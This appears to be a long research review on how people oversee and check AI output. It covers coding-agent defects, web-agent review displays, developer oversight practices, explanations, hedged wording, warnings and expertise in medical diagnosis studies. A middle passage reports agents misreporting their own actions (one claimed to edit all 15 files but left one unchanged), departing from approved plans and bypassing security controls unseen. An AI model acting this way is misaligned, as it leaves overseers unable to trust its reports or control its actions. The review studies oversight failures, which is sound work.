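Most of the 43 failures came from choosing the wrong thing to check. In 23 cases, participants did only generic checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check" its work. In another six, they relied on the required tests alone. In five more, they tested a plausible risk unrelated to the defect. In the last nine, they saw evidence of the defect, but five misread it and four recognised the defect but failed to fix it.

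The programmers had to produce evidence of a problem themselves, by thinking of an input that would make the code go wrong, whereas the students in Skitka's flight simulator had gauges that displayed the evidence whether or not they suspected a problem. Some inputs were much easier to think of than others. Participants fixed the billing defect in 9 of 12 cases, but only 1 of 12 fixed a timetable program that wrongly merged back-to-back classes. The study had only six silent defects, so the overall rate of 39% depends heavily on which ones the researchers chose.

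Participants rarely knew they had missed something. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative. The sixteen people who fixed one silent defect but missed the other rated their checking 0.93 points more thorough, on average, for the one they fixed. They could apparently tell that they had checked one program less carefully, yet still felt sure it worked.

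### Learning from results and from visible failures

After three tasks, participants learned whether their solutions had met the requirements. In the next three, they fixed 51% of the silent defects, up from 28%.

| Share of silent-defect cases | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Checked beyond the required tests | 92% | 91% |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 50% | 63% |
| Produced evidence of the defect | 42% | 57% |
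| Recognised the defect | 31% | 54% |
| Fixed the defect | 28% | 51% |

People were no more likely to do an extra check in the second round, but their checks were more useful. When the evidence revealed a defect, participants recognised it in 11 of 15 cases in the first round and 19 of 20 in the second. Only the gains in recognising and fixing defects were statistically significant, so it is less certain that people chose better tests.

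Every participant saw the results, so the improvement may have come from seeing them or from practice. One participant said the results suggested that "there might be a trap in the questions". Four of every six programs in this experiment were defective, and an employee who receives an agent's work has less reason to suspect a trap. The reported results don't include a false-alarm rate for the correct programs, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from better discernment and how much from suspecting everything.

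A visible failure might also make people more careful with the next piece of work. Participants fixed a silent defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came immediately after a program that had failed its tests, and in 1 of 11 cases when a correct program came in between. Dissanayake's team interpret this as tentative evidence that a failure makes people more attentive only briefly.

The evidence for this is weak. The 11 cases came from six people, and one more success would have doubled the 9% rate. Fading attention is also a poor explanation for the low rate. Participants fixed about 40% of the silent defects that came before the visible failure in the same round, so if the visible failure's effect had simply worn off, the rate should have returned to about 40%. Chance or differences between the six people probably account for part of the gap.

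### A clearer record that raised confidence

Unlike the programmers, who had tests to run, people who check an agent's web research often have only the agent's record of its work and the websites it visited. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies of how to present that record, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. Eight people took part in both of the first two studies.

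In the first study, participants ran several tasks at once with Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web and shows its plan, its actions and screenshots. Ten of the 12 completed attempts at the aquarium question ended with a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it. Three of those six participants noticed, but none of the three got the right answer. Only two of the 12 participants noticed the assumption about residency. The agent had asked one of them about it, and the other happened to be watching at the right moment.

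The second study tested three ways to summarise a finished task: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text linked to screenshots, and a checklist of the answer's requirements with a list of the agent's assumptions. Participants rejected 39% of wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the checklist. However, each summary came with different questions, so the questions may explain the difference.

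Half of the participants said they accepted at least one wrong answer because the agent's process seemed reasonable. This mistake is easy to make when reading a summary of the agent's steps. An agent can plan to visit the right website and compare the right prices, then read the wrong figure from the page. Readers are less likely to notice such an error when the summary is more condensed.

For the final study, the researchers built a display that combined the checklist and assumptions with links to the relevant places in the full record. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with the original display and four with the new one. Half the answers were wrong. Readers can calculate the number of errors caught from the published averages.

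| | Original display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 (73%) | 37 of 48 (77%) |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Average time to catch an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when missing an error (1–7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Confidence when accepting a right answer (1–7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |

Participants caught no more errors with the new display than with the original. Its small advantage in accuracy came from two correct answers that participants rejected with the original display. The new display seemed to save time, but the margin of error for the 41-second difference includes zero.

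The change in confidence is more worrying. With the original display, people were less sure of the wrong answers they accepted than of the right ones, so they could have used their doubts to decide which answers to recheck. With the new display, they were about equally sure of both. This comparison involves only 11 missed errors per display, and the interval for the rise in confidence barely excludes zero.

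The checklist may have caused the problem. The researchers filled it in by hand from the agent's account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as complete got a green tick. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that these ticks may have added to people's confidence. A checklist that relied on separate evidence might work better, but they did not test one. Participants could use a browser freely, and many did the task themselves. Someone who wants a quick answer at work might rely more on the ticks.

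### How developers oversee agents at work

Laboratory participants check an agent's work because the study asks them to. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 software developers, held in July and August 2025, about what they did in their own jobs. Twelve worked at the same company, and nearly all used agents several times a week.

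The developers did much of their oversight before the agent started. They restricted what it could do, wrote standing instructions, agreed on a plan with it and split large tasks into small ones. They rarely watched it work. Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest that small tasks made watching less necessary, because the agent finished quickly and the developer could review the result. Someone who gives an agent a day's work may not be able to wait for the result before checking it.

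The form of oversight developers discussed most was reviewing code after the agent had written it. This was hard because there was a lot of code and they had not written it themselves. Each correction also created more work, because an agent asked to fix one fault might change other parts of the program, and developers felt they had to review everything again. One developer read and approved every line that would join a larger system, while another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes.

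To save time, developers used four shortcuts:

- treating the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it did
- treating passed tests as proof that the code was correct
- skimming the code and the agent's summaries for anything odd
- trusting the agent in areas they did not know well

Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations, since nobody can examine everything an agent does. Interviews can't show how many errors the shortcuts let through, but other studies give reasons to doubt each one.

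The silent defects in Dissanayake's experiment were designed to pass the required tests, so they show that relying on tests can fail, but not how often it does. Developers can reduce the risk by reviewing the tests themselves, as some of those interviewed recommended, but that review is also unreliable. Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, showed 86 programmers short functions with assertions, lines of code that state what must be true of a function's result. Participants correctly judged 74% of the right assertions but 49% of the wrong ones, with about the same confidence in both. With wrong assertions as the signal, these rates give a discernment (d′) of about 0.6, which means the programmers had some ability to tell right assertions from wrong ones.

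Plans are an unreliable guide for a different reason: agents don't always follow them. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) collected 6,623 descriptions of agent failures from Reddit posts. In 11.5% of these, the agent had departed from the expected course, such as an approved plan, and in 10.3% it had misreported its own actions. One user found that an agent had left one of 15 files unchanged after reporting otherwise. These percentages are shares of complaints, so they don't measure how often such failures happen, and they exclude failures that nobody noticed.

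Mittal and colleagues also asked 73 experienced users to rate written examples of failures. Across 23 types of failure, users tended to expect the more serious ones to be harder to notice (the correlation between seriousness and ease of noticing was −0.61). Flattery is visible to the user, for example, but an agent that bypasses a security control may leave no sign of it in the finished work. These ratings are opinions, not measurements of what people notice, but if they are accurate, skimming will tend to catch the less serious failures.

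*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) studied web pages designed to manipulate visitors, for example with hidden terms. In 14 of 16 tasks, participants were less likely to fall for such designs when they supervised an agent as it worked. But they concentrated on the path the agent had chosen and paid less attention to the rest of the page. Eight participants described switching between the agent's written plan and its live actions, and often missed actions because the screen changed too fast. Live supervision can therefore stop a bad action before it takes effect, but the supervisor may still miss a better option that the agent ignored.

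### What a success rate leaves out

Participants in Dissanayake's experiment fixed the defect in 39% of cases, although they did an extra check in 92%. Programmers therefore seem to need help choosing what to test more than they need to check more often. A tool that made test results impossible to misread and every recognised defect easy to fix could have led to at most nine more fixes, raising the success rate to 52%. If a tool had instead led participants to test a relevant risk in the 29 cases where they did not, and they had then succeeded as often as the others who tested one (26 of 40), they would have fixed about 19 more defects, raising the rate to 66%. That estimate is probably optimistic, because the people who chose poor tests may also have been worse at interpreting the results, and beginners fixed fewer defects than advanced programmers.

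A success rate can also be zero even when people detect the error. This happened with the aquarium tickets that had an estimated price. Half of the people affected noticed the estimate, but they needed the correct price rather than a warning.

Measuring stages has its own weakness, because software can't record what participants are thinking. Participants who fixed a silent defect spent 62% of the task without typing, compared with 43% for those who missed it. Some of that time may have gone into careful reading, which leaves little trace in a log. A person who reads the code closely and wrongly concludes that it works could therefore look like someone who did only a generic check. The researchers also had to interpret what participants were trying to do. A second person independently labeled about a quarter of the messages and test code, and 75% of those labels matched the original ones.

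The same approach can work outside a laboratory. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues, 2026) examined the complete logs of three experiments in which one scientist directed a team of AI agents. For each correction, the study traced who introduced the error, who caught it and who fixed it. Between 59% and 68% of corrections involved more than one participant, human or AI.

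In one case, the scientist asked for measurements that could be as little as 0.01 mm apart. The lead agent confirmed the setting, but the scientist saw on a plot that the measurements still lay on a 0.05 mm grid, and another agent corrected the code. The agents often found errors by examining code and logs, while the scientist often found them by checking whether the results made physical sense. The scientist caught someone else's error in 8% to 18% of all corrections, depending on the experiment, but made only one fix across all three experiments, so counting only fixes would greatly understate the value of the scientist's checking.

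An AI model did most of the sorting of these logs, and a human annotator confirmed between 62% and 86% of the sampled chains of events. Because the logs cover only one scientist, the percentages may reflect that person as much as they reflect working with agents. The logs also identify only errors that someone eventually caught, so they can show who found and repaired a mistake, but not what share of mistakes went undetected.

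## Experiments on explanations, warnings and forced pauses

The checklist for agents' work did not help people catch more errors. Many other displays show the reasons for an answer, in the hope that people will then judge it better. A wrong answer should have a flaw somewhere in its reasoning, and a reader who sees the flaw can reject the answer. But explanations could instead make right and wrong answers more convincing by the same amount, because readers may take a fluent explanation as a sign of competence, and an LLM can write one for almost any answer.

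If explanations expose errors, people should accept fewer wrong outputs and at least as many right ones, which would raise their discernment (d′). If explanations only persuade, people should accept more of both, which would change their readiness to accept (c) but not their discernment. Warnings and forced pauses can make people accept fewer outputs of both kinds, which would look like a success if researchers counted only accepted errors.

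### Explanations that describe the model

In several early experiments, people who saw AI advice with explanations made better decisions than people working alone. But *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) points out that the AI in those studies was far more accurate than the participants, who could therefore improve just by accepting more of its answers.

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), Bansal, Wu and colleagues removed this advantage by choosing tasks that people and the AI did about equally well. Groups of about 100 people judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from law-school admission tests. Some saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and others also saw an explanation, such as the phrases in a review that had most influenced the AI. On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI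 84%. People who saw the AI's confidence reached 89%, and those who also saw an explanation reached 88%.

Explanations did not significantly improve overall accuracy in any of the three tasks. On the beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's answer raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, as the persuasion hypothesis predicts. On the book reviews, explanations improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Most people could spot the AI's mistakes on those reviews without help, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that people relied on the AI less after seeing such obvious mistakes. The team also tried presenting arguments for two answers whenever the AI was unsure. People then agreed with the AI's uncertain answers less often, but their accuracy did not rise, perhaps because doubting those answers did not help them find better ones.

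Explanations did slightly better in the hotel-review experiment by Schemmer and colleagues. Highlighting influential words raised RAIR (right advice adopted) by 9.3 percentage points, while RSR (wrong advice resisted) fell only from 71.9% to 69.5%, which was not significant. RSR should have fallen about as much as RAIR rose if the highlights had merely persuaded people to follow the advice more often. This suggests a small gain in discernment among people who had shown almost none. But the rise in RAIR only just reached significance, and participants with highlights still judged only 56.3% of the reviews correctly.

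### When checking is easier than doing the task

Fok and Weld argue that highlighted words usually don't help because they show what influenced the model, not whether its answer is right. Even if an explanation shows exactly how a model judged a hotel review, the reader still has to work out whether the review is fake. They think an explanation helps only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer.

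Their main example is an AI that says whether a maze has a way out. A person can check a bare "yes" only by solving the maze, but can trace a highlighted path in seconds. A passage from a trusted source can make the answer to a factual question similarly easy to check. Some checks can confirm an answer but not refute it. A valid path proves that the maze has a way out, but a path that runs through a wall does not prove that there is none.

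Fok and Weld compared 29 results from earlier studies. In all five where the explanation let people verify the AI's answer, people and AI together did better than either alone. They also did better together in three of the other 24, but in those three, people did as well when they saw only the AI's answers and confidence. However, Fok and Weld decided for themselves which explanations allowed verification, and the results were already known when they did so. They also think most tasks do not allow easy verification, whatever the explanation.

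*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) reports five maze experiments with 731 people. On easy mazes, people accepted the AI's wrong answers about as often with explanations as without. On harder mazes, where checking the explanation took much less effort than solving the maze, people accepted fewer wrong answers when they had explanations. The reduction was larger when the explanation was easier to follow. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when correct answers earned them more money.

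Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that overreliance is partly a choice about whether checking is worth the effort. A rough version of their argument is that checking pays when:

Chance of an error × chance that the check reveals it × cost of missing it > cost of the check

Suppose a missed error adds an hour of later work, and a five-minute check catches 80% of errors. At an error rate of 20%, each check saves an average of 9.6 minutes of later work, so it is worth doing. At an error rate of 5%, the saving falls to 2.4 minutes, which is less than the check takes. An explanation that cut the check to two minutes would make it worthwhile even at the lower rate. Someone who must check but won't have to repair the damage has less reason to check than this calculation suggests.

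### Sources and contradictions as independent evidence

A model's explanation is weak evidence that its answer is right if the model can defend wrong answers as well as right ones. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time and gives convincing explanations for 95% of both its right and wrong answers. A reader who finds an explanation convincing should still think the answer is 80% likely to be right. Now suppose the reader opens a source that supports 95% of the model's right answers and 10% of its wrong ones. If the source supports the answer, the chance that it is right rises to 97%, and if not, it falls to 18%. The source helps because it does not share most of the model's mistakes. If the model took a false claim from the page it cites, a reader who opens that page will find the same error.

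Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, compared explanations with sources. They gave 308 people eight factual questions, each with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. A fictional assistant called Theta answered half of them wrongly. Its answers came with a paragraph of explanation, three links, both or neither. The table adds discernment and readiness to accept (c), both calculated from the average acceptance rates. A positive c means a tendency to accept.

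| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | c | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 | 0.61 | 58 seconds |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 | 0.86 | 64 seconds |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 | 0.55 | 79 seconds |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 | 0.79 | 82 seconds |

Discernment was below zero without any support because the researchers had picked questions that most people got wrong in a pilot. Explanations mainly made people more willing to accept answers. Links improved discernment and barely changed how willing people were to accept answers, but they added about 20 seconds per question. People who saw both accepted more wrong answers than people who saw only links, so adding the explanation removed much of the protection that links gave.

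The links could have helped more, but 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When Theta was wrong, participants answered correctly 37.0% of the time if they opened a link and 24.2% if they were offered links but opened none. Those who opened a link also spent about twice as long on the question. They may have been more careful to begin with, so the links do not necessarily explain the whole difference. The linked pages were mostly accurate, but participants who opened one still usually answered these questions incorrectly.

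Twenty-nine participants said they had rejected answers because no sources were given. In this experiment, the presence of links didn't indicate whether an answer was correct, because the researchers had assigned them to right and wrong answers at random. Links can also make a wrong answer more persuasive if the reader assumes they support it, as may have happened to physicians in the dermatology study described earlier.

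A contradiction in an explanation shows the reader that something is wrong without any outside source. The explanation in one of Theta's wrong answers began by affirming the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. It then put Brazil's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million, which makes Brazil's share about half. The claim and the figures cannot both be right, however reliable the assistant usually is, but the reader still has to work out which is wrong.

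Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained contradictions that the researchers had not planned. People accepted 69.7% of these answers, compared with 83.3% of wrong answers with consistent explanations and about 73% of wrong answers with no explanation. The contradictions therefore roughly cancelled the persuasive effect of having an explanation. Because there were only three such questions, their subject matter may explain part of the difference. No right answer came with a contradictory explanation, so the study cannot show how often people would reject a right answer because of a harmless slip.

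### Showing the model's reasoning

Step-by-step reasoning gives readers more places to find a mistake. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) tested whether the layout of the reasoning affects how well people find mistakes. They had GPT-5 write solutions to arithmetic, logic and factual problems in six formats, then planted one error in some of the solutions. Fifty people recruited through university class announcements had to pick the step with the error or report that there was none.

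| Format | Planted errors located | False alarms on correct reasoning | Chosen as favourite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 60.0% | 12.5% | 6% |
| Plain sequence of steps | 95.5% | 7.7% | 22% |
| Most common answer from several attempts | 73.2% | 12.5% | 0% |
| Plan, then its execution | 57.1% | 19.2% | 26% |
| Series of smaller problems | 90.5% | 20.8% | 22% |
| General template applied to the problem | 52.2% | 17.4% | 14% |

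Participants located the most errors and raised the fewest false alarms with the plain sequence of steps, so they didn't find more errors just because they were more suspicious. Their preferences were a poor guide to what helped them. The plan was the most popular format, but participants located only 57.1% of the errors in it. They most often chose the series of smaller problems as the format that made errors easiest to locate. They located most of the errors in that format, but also rejected correct reasoning more often than in any other.

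The ranking is uncertain because each participant judged each format only once in this task. Each format therefore received at most 50 judgements, split between correct and altered reasoning. The errors also differed between formats. Lim and colleagues planted errors in factual problems only for the series of smaller problems and the template, so the test may have been harder for those two formats.

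A larger experiment with professionals also found a benefit from plain steps, although its explanation for the benefit is less convincing. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) had 101 US radiologists each diagnose 20 cases from short descriptions and scans. One group worked without AI. The others saw a diagnosis from GPT-4 with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with brief reasons, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy in the step-by-step group was 12.2 percentage points higher than in the unaided group and 7.2 points higher than in the group given little or no explanation (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2).

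Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the model's step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct its errors, but the acceptance rates give this little support. Radiologists followed 30.4% of wrong diagnoses when they saw the reasoning. Without it, they followed 25.0% or 30.6%, depending on whether the short text around the diagnosis was right. The difference was clearer for right diagnoses, of which they followed 91% to 94% with the reasoning and 81% to 90% without it.

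Part of the benefit probably came from better advice. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and in 75% when it gave only a diagnosis. An analysis that adjusted for whether the advice was right still favoured step-by-step reasoning. But the reasoning had no significant advantage in cases where the model was right in every format or wrong in every format. That comparison leaves out cases where the format changed the model's answer, which makes an effect harder to detect.

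Radiologists were most likely to adopt the model's errors when it gave a list of five diagnoses. They followed the first diagnosis on the list in 63% to 80% of the cases where it was wrong. Spitzer and colleagues think the list may have discouraged them from considering other diagnoses. The model also made mistakes on partly different cases in each format, so the errors in the list may have been more convincing.

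### Confident and hesitant wording

A model's answers can also include phrases that express confidence or doubt, such as "it's definitely" or "I think". These can improve discernment only if they track how often the model is right. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, tested three models on 7,494 exam questions in five languages, prompting them to include such phrases. When GPT-4o used strong wording in English, it was right 88.7% of the time, compared with 81.0% across all the questions. For the smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 62.0% and 59.4%, so its strong wording was almost useless for judging whether an answer was right.

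Rathi and colleagues recruited 45 people who spoke both English and French, and the same number for German and for Japanese. Participants saw a hard geography question and only the opening words of a reply, then chose whether to rely on the reply or look up the answer themselves. They relied on strongly worded replies 66.3% of the time in English and 78.9% in Japanese. They relied even more often on replies with no expression of confidence, strong or weak.

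The same hedge may also work differently in another language. Bilingual speakers were more willing to rely on hedged replies in Japanese than in English, perhaps because hedging is a normal part of Japanese speech. GPT-4o used weak wording in 59% of its Japanese answers, far more than in English, but the extra hedging may not make those answers safer. A designer who tested a model's wording only on English readers could overestimate how much caution it would produce in Japan.

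Rathi and colleagues estimate the danger by multiplying the share of strongly worded answers that are wrong by the rate at which people rely on strong wording. For GPT-4o, this gives 7.5% in English and 11.7% in Japanese. Participants never saw the answers, so nobody in the experiment accepted an actual wrong one. The estimate assumes that people rely on right and wrong answers equally often, so it cannot show whether the wording affected discernment.

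### Warnings and forced pauses

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, compared three ways of making people more careful. In a randomised experiment, 400 people answered two difficult logic questions and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. They answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o that was either good or bad, and answered again. For some, the advice ended with a reminder to verify it. For others, it had coloured highlights on words to which the model had assigned a low probability, or it gave the reasoning but left readers to work out the answer. These were the results for the logic questions:

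| | RAIR | RSR | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary advice | 0.66 | 0.44 | 1.10 |
| Reminder to verify | 0.71 | 0.56 | 1.27 |
| Highlighted words | 0.52 | 0.62 | 1.14 |
| Answer left out | 0.58 | 0.63 | 1.21 |

Here, RSR also includes cases where the person and the model gave different wrong answers. A sum of 1 would again mean that people switched indiscriminately.

Highlighting made people reject more wrong advice but also appeared to make them reject more right advice, so the sum of wrong advice rejected and right advice accepted hardly changed. The colours mark unusual words, which may not be where the false claims are. A model may divide its probability among several words that would each make a statement true, or give a high probability to every word of a false one. People who saw the highlighting also took longer and rated the advice as less accurate and less helpful.

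The reminder was the only change that significantly improved the balance between following helpful advice and following harmful advice. It took little extra time and is the easiest change to add. But the result comes from two logic questions and did not recur in the jar task. Bo and colleagues did not correct for multiple comparisons, so the result may be due to chance. They also warn that people could learn to ignore a reminder they see every day, and each participant in this experiment saw it only four times.

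In the jar task, leaving out the answer raised RSR from 0.15 to 0.43 but lowered RAIR from 0.91 to 0.67, counting any move towards the model's estimate as reliance. People mostly just became less willing to use the advice, perhaps because they had to finish the calculation themselves. They also spent nearly twice as long on the advice, relative to the time they had taken to answer alone.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, instead varied when people saw the AI's advice. Their 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of cases. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others saw them only after clicking a button, giving their own answer, or waiting 30 seconds.

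When the AI was wrong, the delayed designs together reduced the share of people who chose its ingredient from 64% to 48%, and raised the share who chose the right one from 8% to 27%. Without any AI, far more people (49%) chose the right ingredient for the same meals. The three delayed designs did not differ significantly from one another, so making people wait 30 seconds had no clear benefit over having them click a button.

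Overall accuracy was 56% with immediate advice and 57% with delayed advice. These averages imply that discernment (d′) rose from roughly 0.2 to 0.5, but that correct choices fell from about 72% to 67% when the AI was right. If the same rates held in other settings, forced pauses would improve accuracy only if the AI was wrong more than about a fifth of the time. With an AI that was wrong 5% of the time, they would lower accuracy by about four percentage points, though they could still be worthwhile if accepting a wrong answer did far more harm than rejecting a right one.

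## Comparisons across expertise and kinds of task

A pause or an explanation helps only people who can use it, so expertise should affect how many errors a person catches. But researchers use "expertise" to mean several different things. A radiologist may know a lot about breast cancer (subject knowledge) and read mammograms accurately (task skill), but have little experience with AI and so not know where a system tends to fail. They may also misjudge their own skill. Most studies sort people by job title or years of practice, which partly reflect subject knowledge and task skill but are poor measures of experience with AI or how well people judge their own skill.

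Researchers can't assign expertise at random, as they can with wrong advice. Besides having more experience, senior doctors differ from junior ones in age, training, caseload and willingness to contradict a machine. A comparison between the groups can therefore show which one accepts more errors, but not whether experience is the reason.

### Radiologists with right and wrong suggestions

In the best-known comparison, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast images. The radiologists saw suggestions that they wrongly believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were right, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

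| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups did about equally well when the suggestions were right. When the suggestions were wrong, the most experienced radiologists were correct more than twice as often as the least experienced, but still got over half of those mammograms wrong. The effect of experience on overall accuracy depends on how often the suggestions are wrong. At the experiment's error rate of 30%, these results give an overall accuracy of 71% for the most experienced group and 62% for the least experienced. If 5% of suggestions were wrong and people responded in the same way, the figures would be 80% and 77%.

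The trade publication Diagnostic Imaging notes that the study did not compare these results with reading without AI. The gap could therefore come from a difference in resistance to wrong advice or in unaided skill. If both groups would have rated 80% of the 12 mammograms correctly alone, the very experienced readers kept 57% of their correct ratings despite wrong advice and the inexperienced kept only 25%, so experience went with greater resistance. But if the inexperienced would have rated only 35% correctly alone, and the very experienced still 80%, both groups kept 57% and the whole gap comes from unaided skill.

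### Who gains from good output

Newer studies recorded what doctors answered without AI. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave 28 doctors at a Chinese hospital five cases each. The doctors diagnosed each case alone, revised their diagnosis after seeing ten suggestions from ChatGPT-o1, and revised it again after seeing the model's reasoning. There were seven doctors in each of four groups: recent graduates of residency training, attending physicians from other specialties, attending haematologists and consultant haematologists.

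Working alone, attending physicians from other specialties did worse than attending haematologists, so subject knowledge seems to have mattered more than rank. The two groups without specialist knowledge improved significantly after seeing the list, while the haematologists, who had started with high scores, did not. Afterwards the four groups no longer differed significantly, although groups of seven are too small to show that the gap had closed.

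Yu and colleagues call the model's output "biased" if the right diagnosis was missing from its list. Doctors who saw such a list were far less likely to improve, and seeing the reasoning did not help. This shows that bad output removes the benefit of AI, since a list without the right diagnosis gives a doctor nothing useful to adopt. It doesn't show how much harm bad output does, because the analysis groups doctors who stayed the same with those who got worse.

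In a larger study, senior doctors gained about as much as less senior ones. In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026), 42 orthopaedic physicians diagnosed 40 written cases before and after seeing suggestions from Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's main diagnosis was right in 36 of the cases. Accuracy rose from 42% to 69% among intermediate physicians and from 59% to 83% among senior ones.

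The senior physicians improved about as much as the intermediate group, despite having fewer errors to correct. They corrected 148 of 248 wrong first diagnoses (60%), compared with 287 of 624 (46%) for the intermediate group. Knowing more may have helped them recognise a right answer. No physician changed a right diagnosis to a wrong one, but they had few chances to do so because the model's main diagnosis was wrong in only four cases. The physicians also did both rounds on the same day, so some of the improvement may have come from a second look at the cases.

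Experience can also make people reject good advice. Yi, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, asked three professors, five senior residents and five junior residents to diagnose 100 ear images. The doctors first worked alone, then repeated the task three months later with an image-recognition system that was right on 95 of the images. The last two rows of the table are calculated from the published counts, with ranges where those counts don't determine the exact number.

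| | Professors | Senior residents | Junior residents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy alone | 78.7% | 65.0% | 54.4% |
| Accuracy with AI | 89.7% | 93.8% | 86.6% |
| Correct diagnoses when the AI was wrong | 11 of 15 | 14–17 of 25 | 8–10 of 25 |
| Wrong diagnoses when the AI was right | 27 of 285 (9%) | 20–23 of 475 (4–5%) | 50–52 of 475 (11%) |

The professors did at least as well as the senior residents on the images the AI got wrong, and much better than the junior residents. They still ranked below the senior residents overall because they made more errors on the 95 images where the AI was right. Underreliance explains only about half of these errors. In the rest, the professors had diagnosed the image correctly alone and the AI agreed with them, but they changed to a wrong diagnosis. Yi and colleagues attribute such changes to ordinary variation between readings. The AI was wrong on only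 five images and there were only three professors, so a few different decisions could change the ranking.

Two more medical studies suggest that experienced clinicians can be better at resisting an AI's wrong advice but worse at using its correct advice. *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* reports a measure of how far an AI misled people, with values above 1 meaning that it pushed them towards wrong diagnoses. The value was 1.4 for medical students and 0.9 for physicians with at least 11 years' experience. But in *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, a study of an oesophageal disease, experts were more likely than non-experts to abandon a correct diagnosis when the AI's suggestion was also correct.

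### People who overestimate themselves

People who overestimate their ability at a task might reject advice they need. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) tested this with 249 people and multiple-choice logic puzzles. Participants answered alone, saw an AI's advice and answered again. The advice was right on four of every six puzzles. After the first six, participants estimated how many of their final answers were correct.

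| | Underestimated their score | Estimated it correctly | Overestimated it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy | 72% | 61% | 45% |
| Switch fraction | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.32 |
| RAIR (right advice adopted) | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.27 |
| RSR (wrong advice resisted) | 0.67 | 0.41 | 0.27 |

He et al. conclude that people who overestimate themselves rely on AI too little. The low RAIR fits this conclusion, but the low RSR does not, because people who only trusted themselves too much should have been good at resisting wrong advice. However, the RSR figures are rough, since each person saw only two wrong suggestions in the six puzzles.

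He and colleagues formed the groups by comparing each person's estimated score with their actual score on the same puzzles, which is a bigger problem. Suppose two people think they got four right. One accepts two pieces of good advice and scores four, so the estimate counts as accurate. The other rejects the same advice, scores two and counts as an overestimator. Rejecting the advice put this person in the overestimating group, so the result doesn't show that overconfidence caused the rejection.

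About half the participants then worked through four puzzles with feedback and explanations of their mistakes. On the next six puzzles, RAIR among those who had overestimated themselves rose from 0.24 to 0.36, while accuracy among those who had underestimated themselves fell from 73% to 55%. He and colleagues suggest that the tutorial may have made the second group overconfident or less willing to rely on the AI. Chance alone could produce the same pattern, because people with unusually low or high scores tend to score closer to their average next time. He and colleagues also compared everyone who had the tutorial with everyone who did not, regardless of their first scores, and found no significant difference in accuracy or reliance. Measuring overconfidence on separate puzzles, solved without AI, would avoid both problems.

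### Telling skill from resistance

Expertise could raise unaided skill, make people less likely to accept errors, or both. To tell which, researchers would need to measure how well people at each level do alone, then randomly give them right or wrong advice on comparable cases. If experts and novices keep the same share of their right answers when given wrong advice, the experts are more skilled but no better at resisting errors. If the experts keep a larger share, they also resist errors better, provided they don't also reject right advice more often.

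*Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends that clinical studies record the clinician's initial decision, the AI's result and the final decision, and report performance by level of experience. The professors' changes of mind about ear images show that such a study also needs a group that judges the same cases twice without AI. Otherwise, researchers may attribute ordinary inconsistency to the AI.

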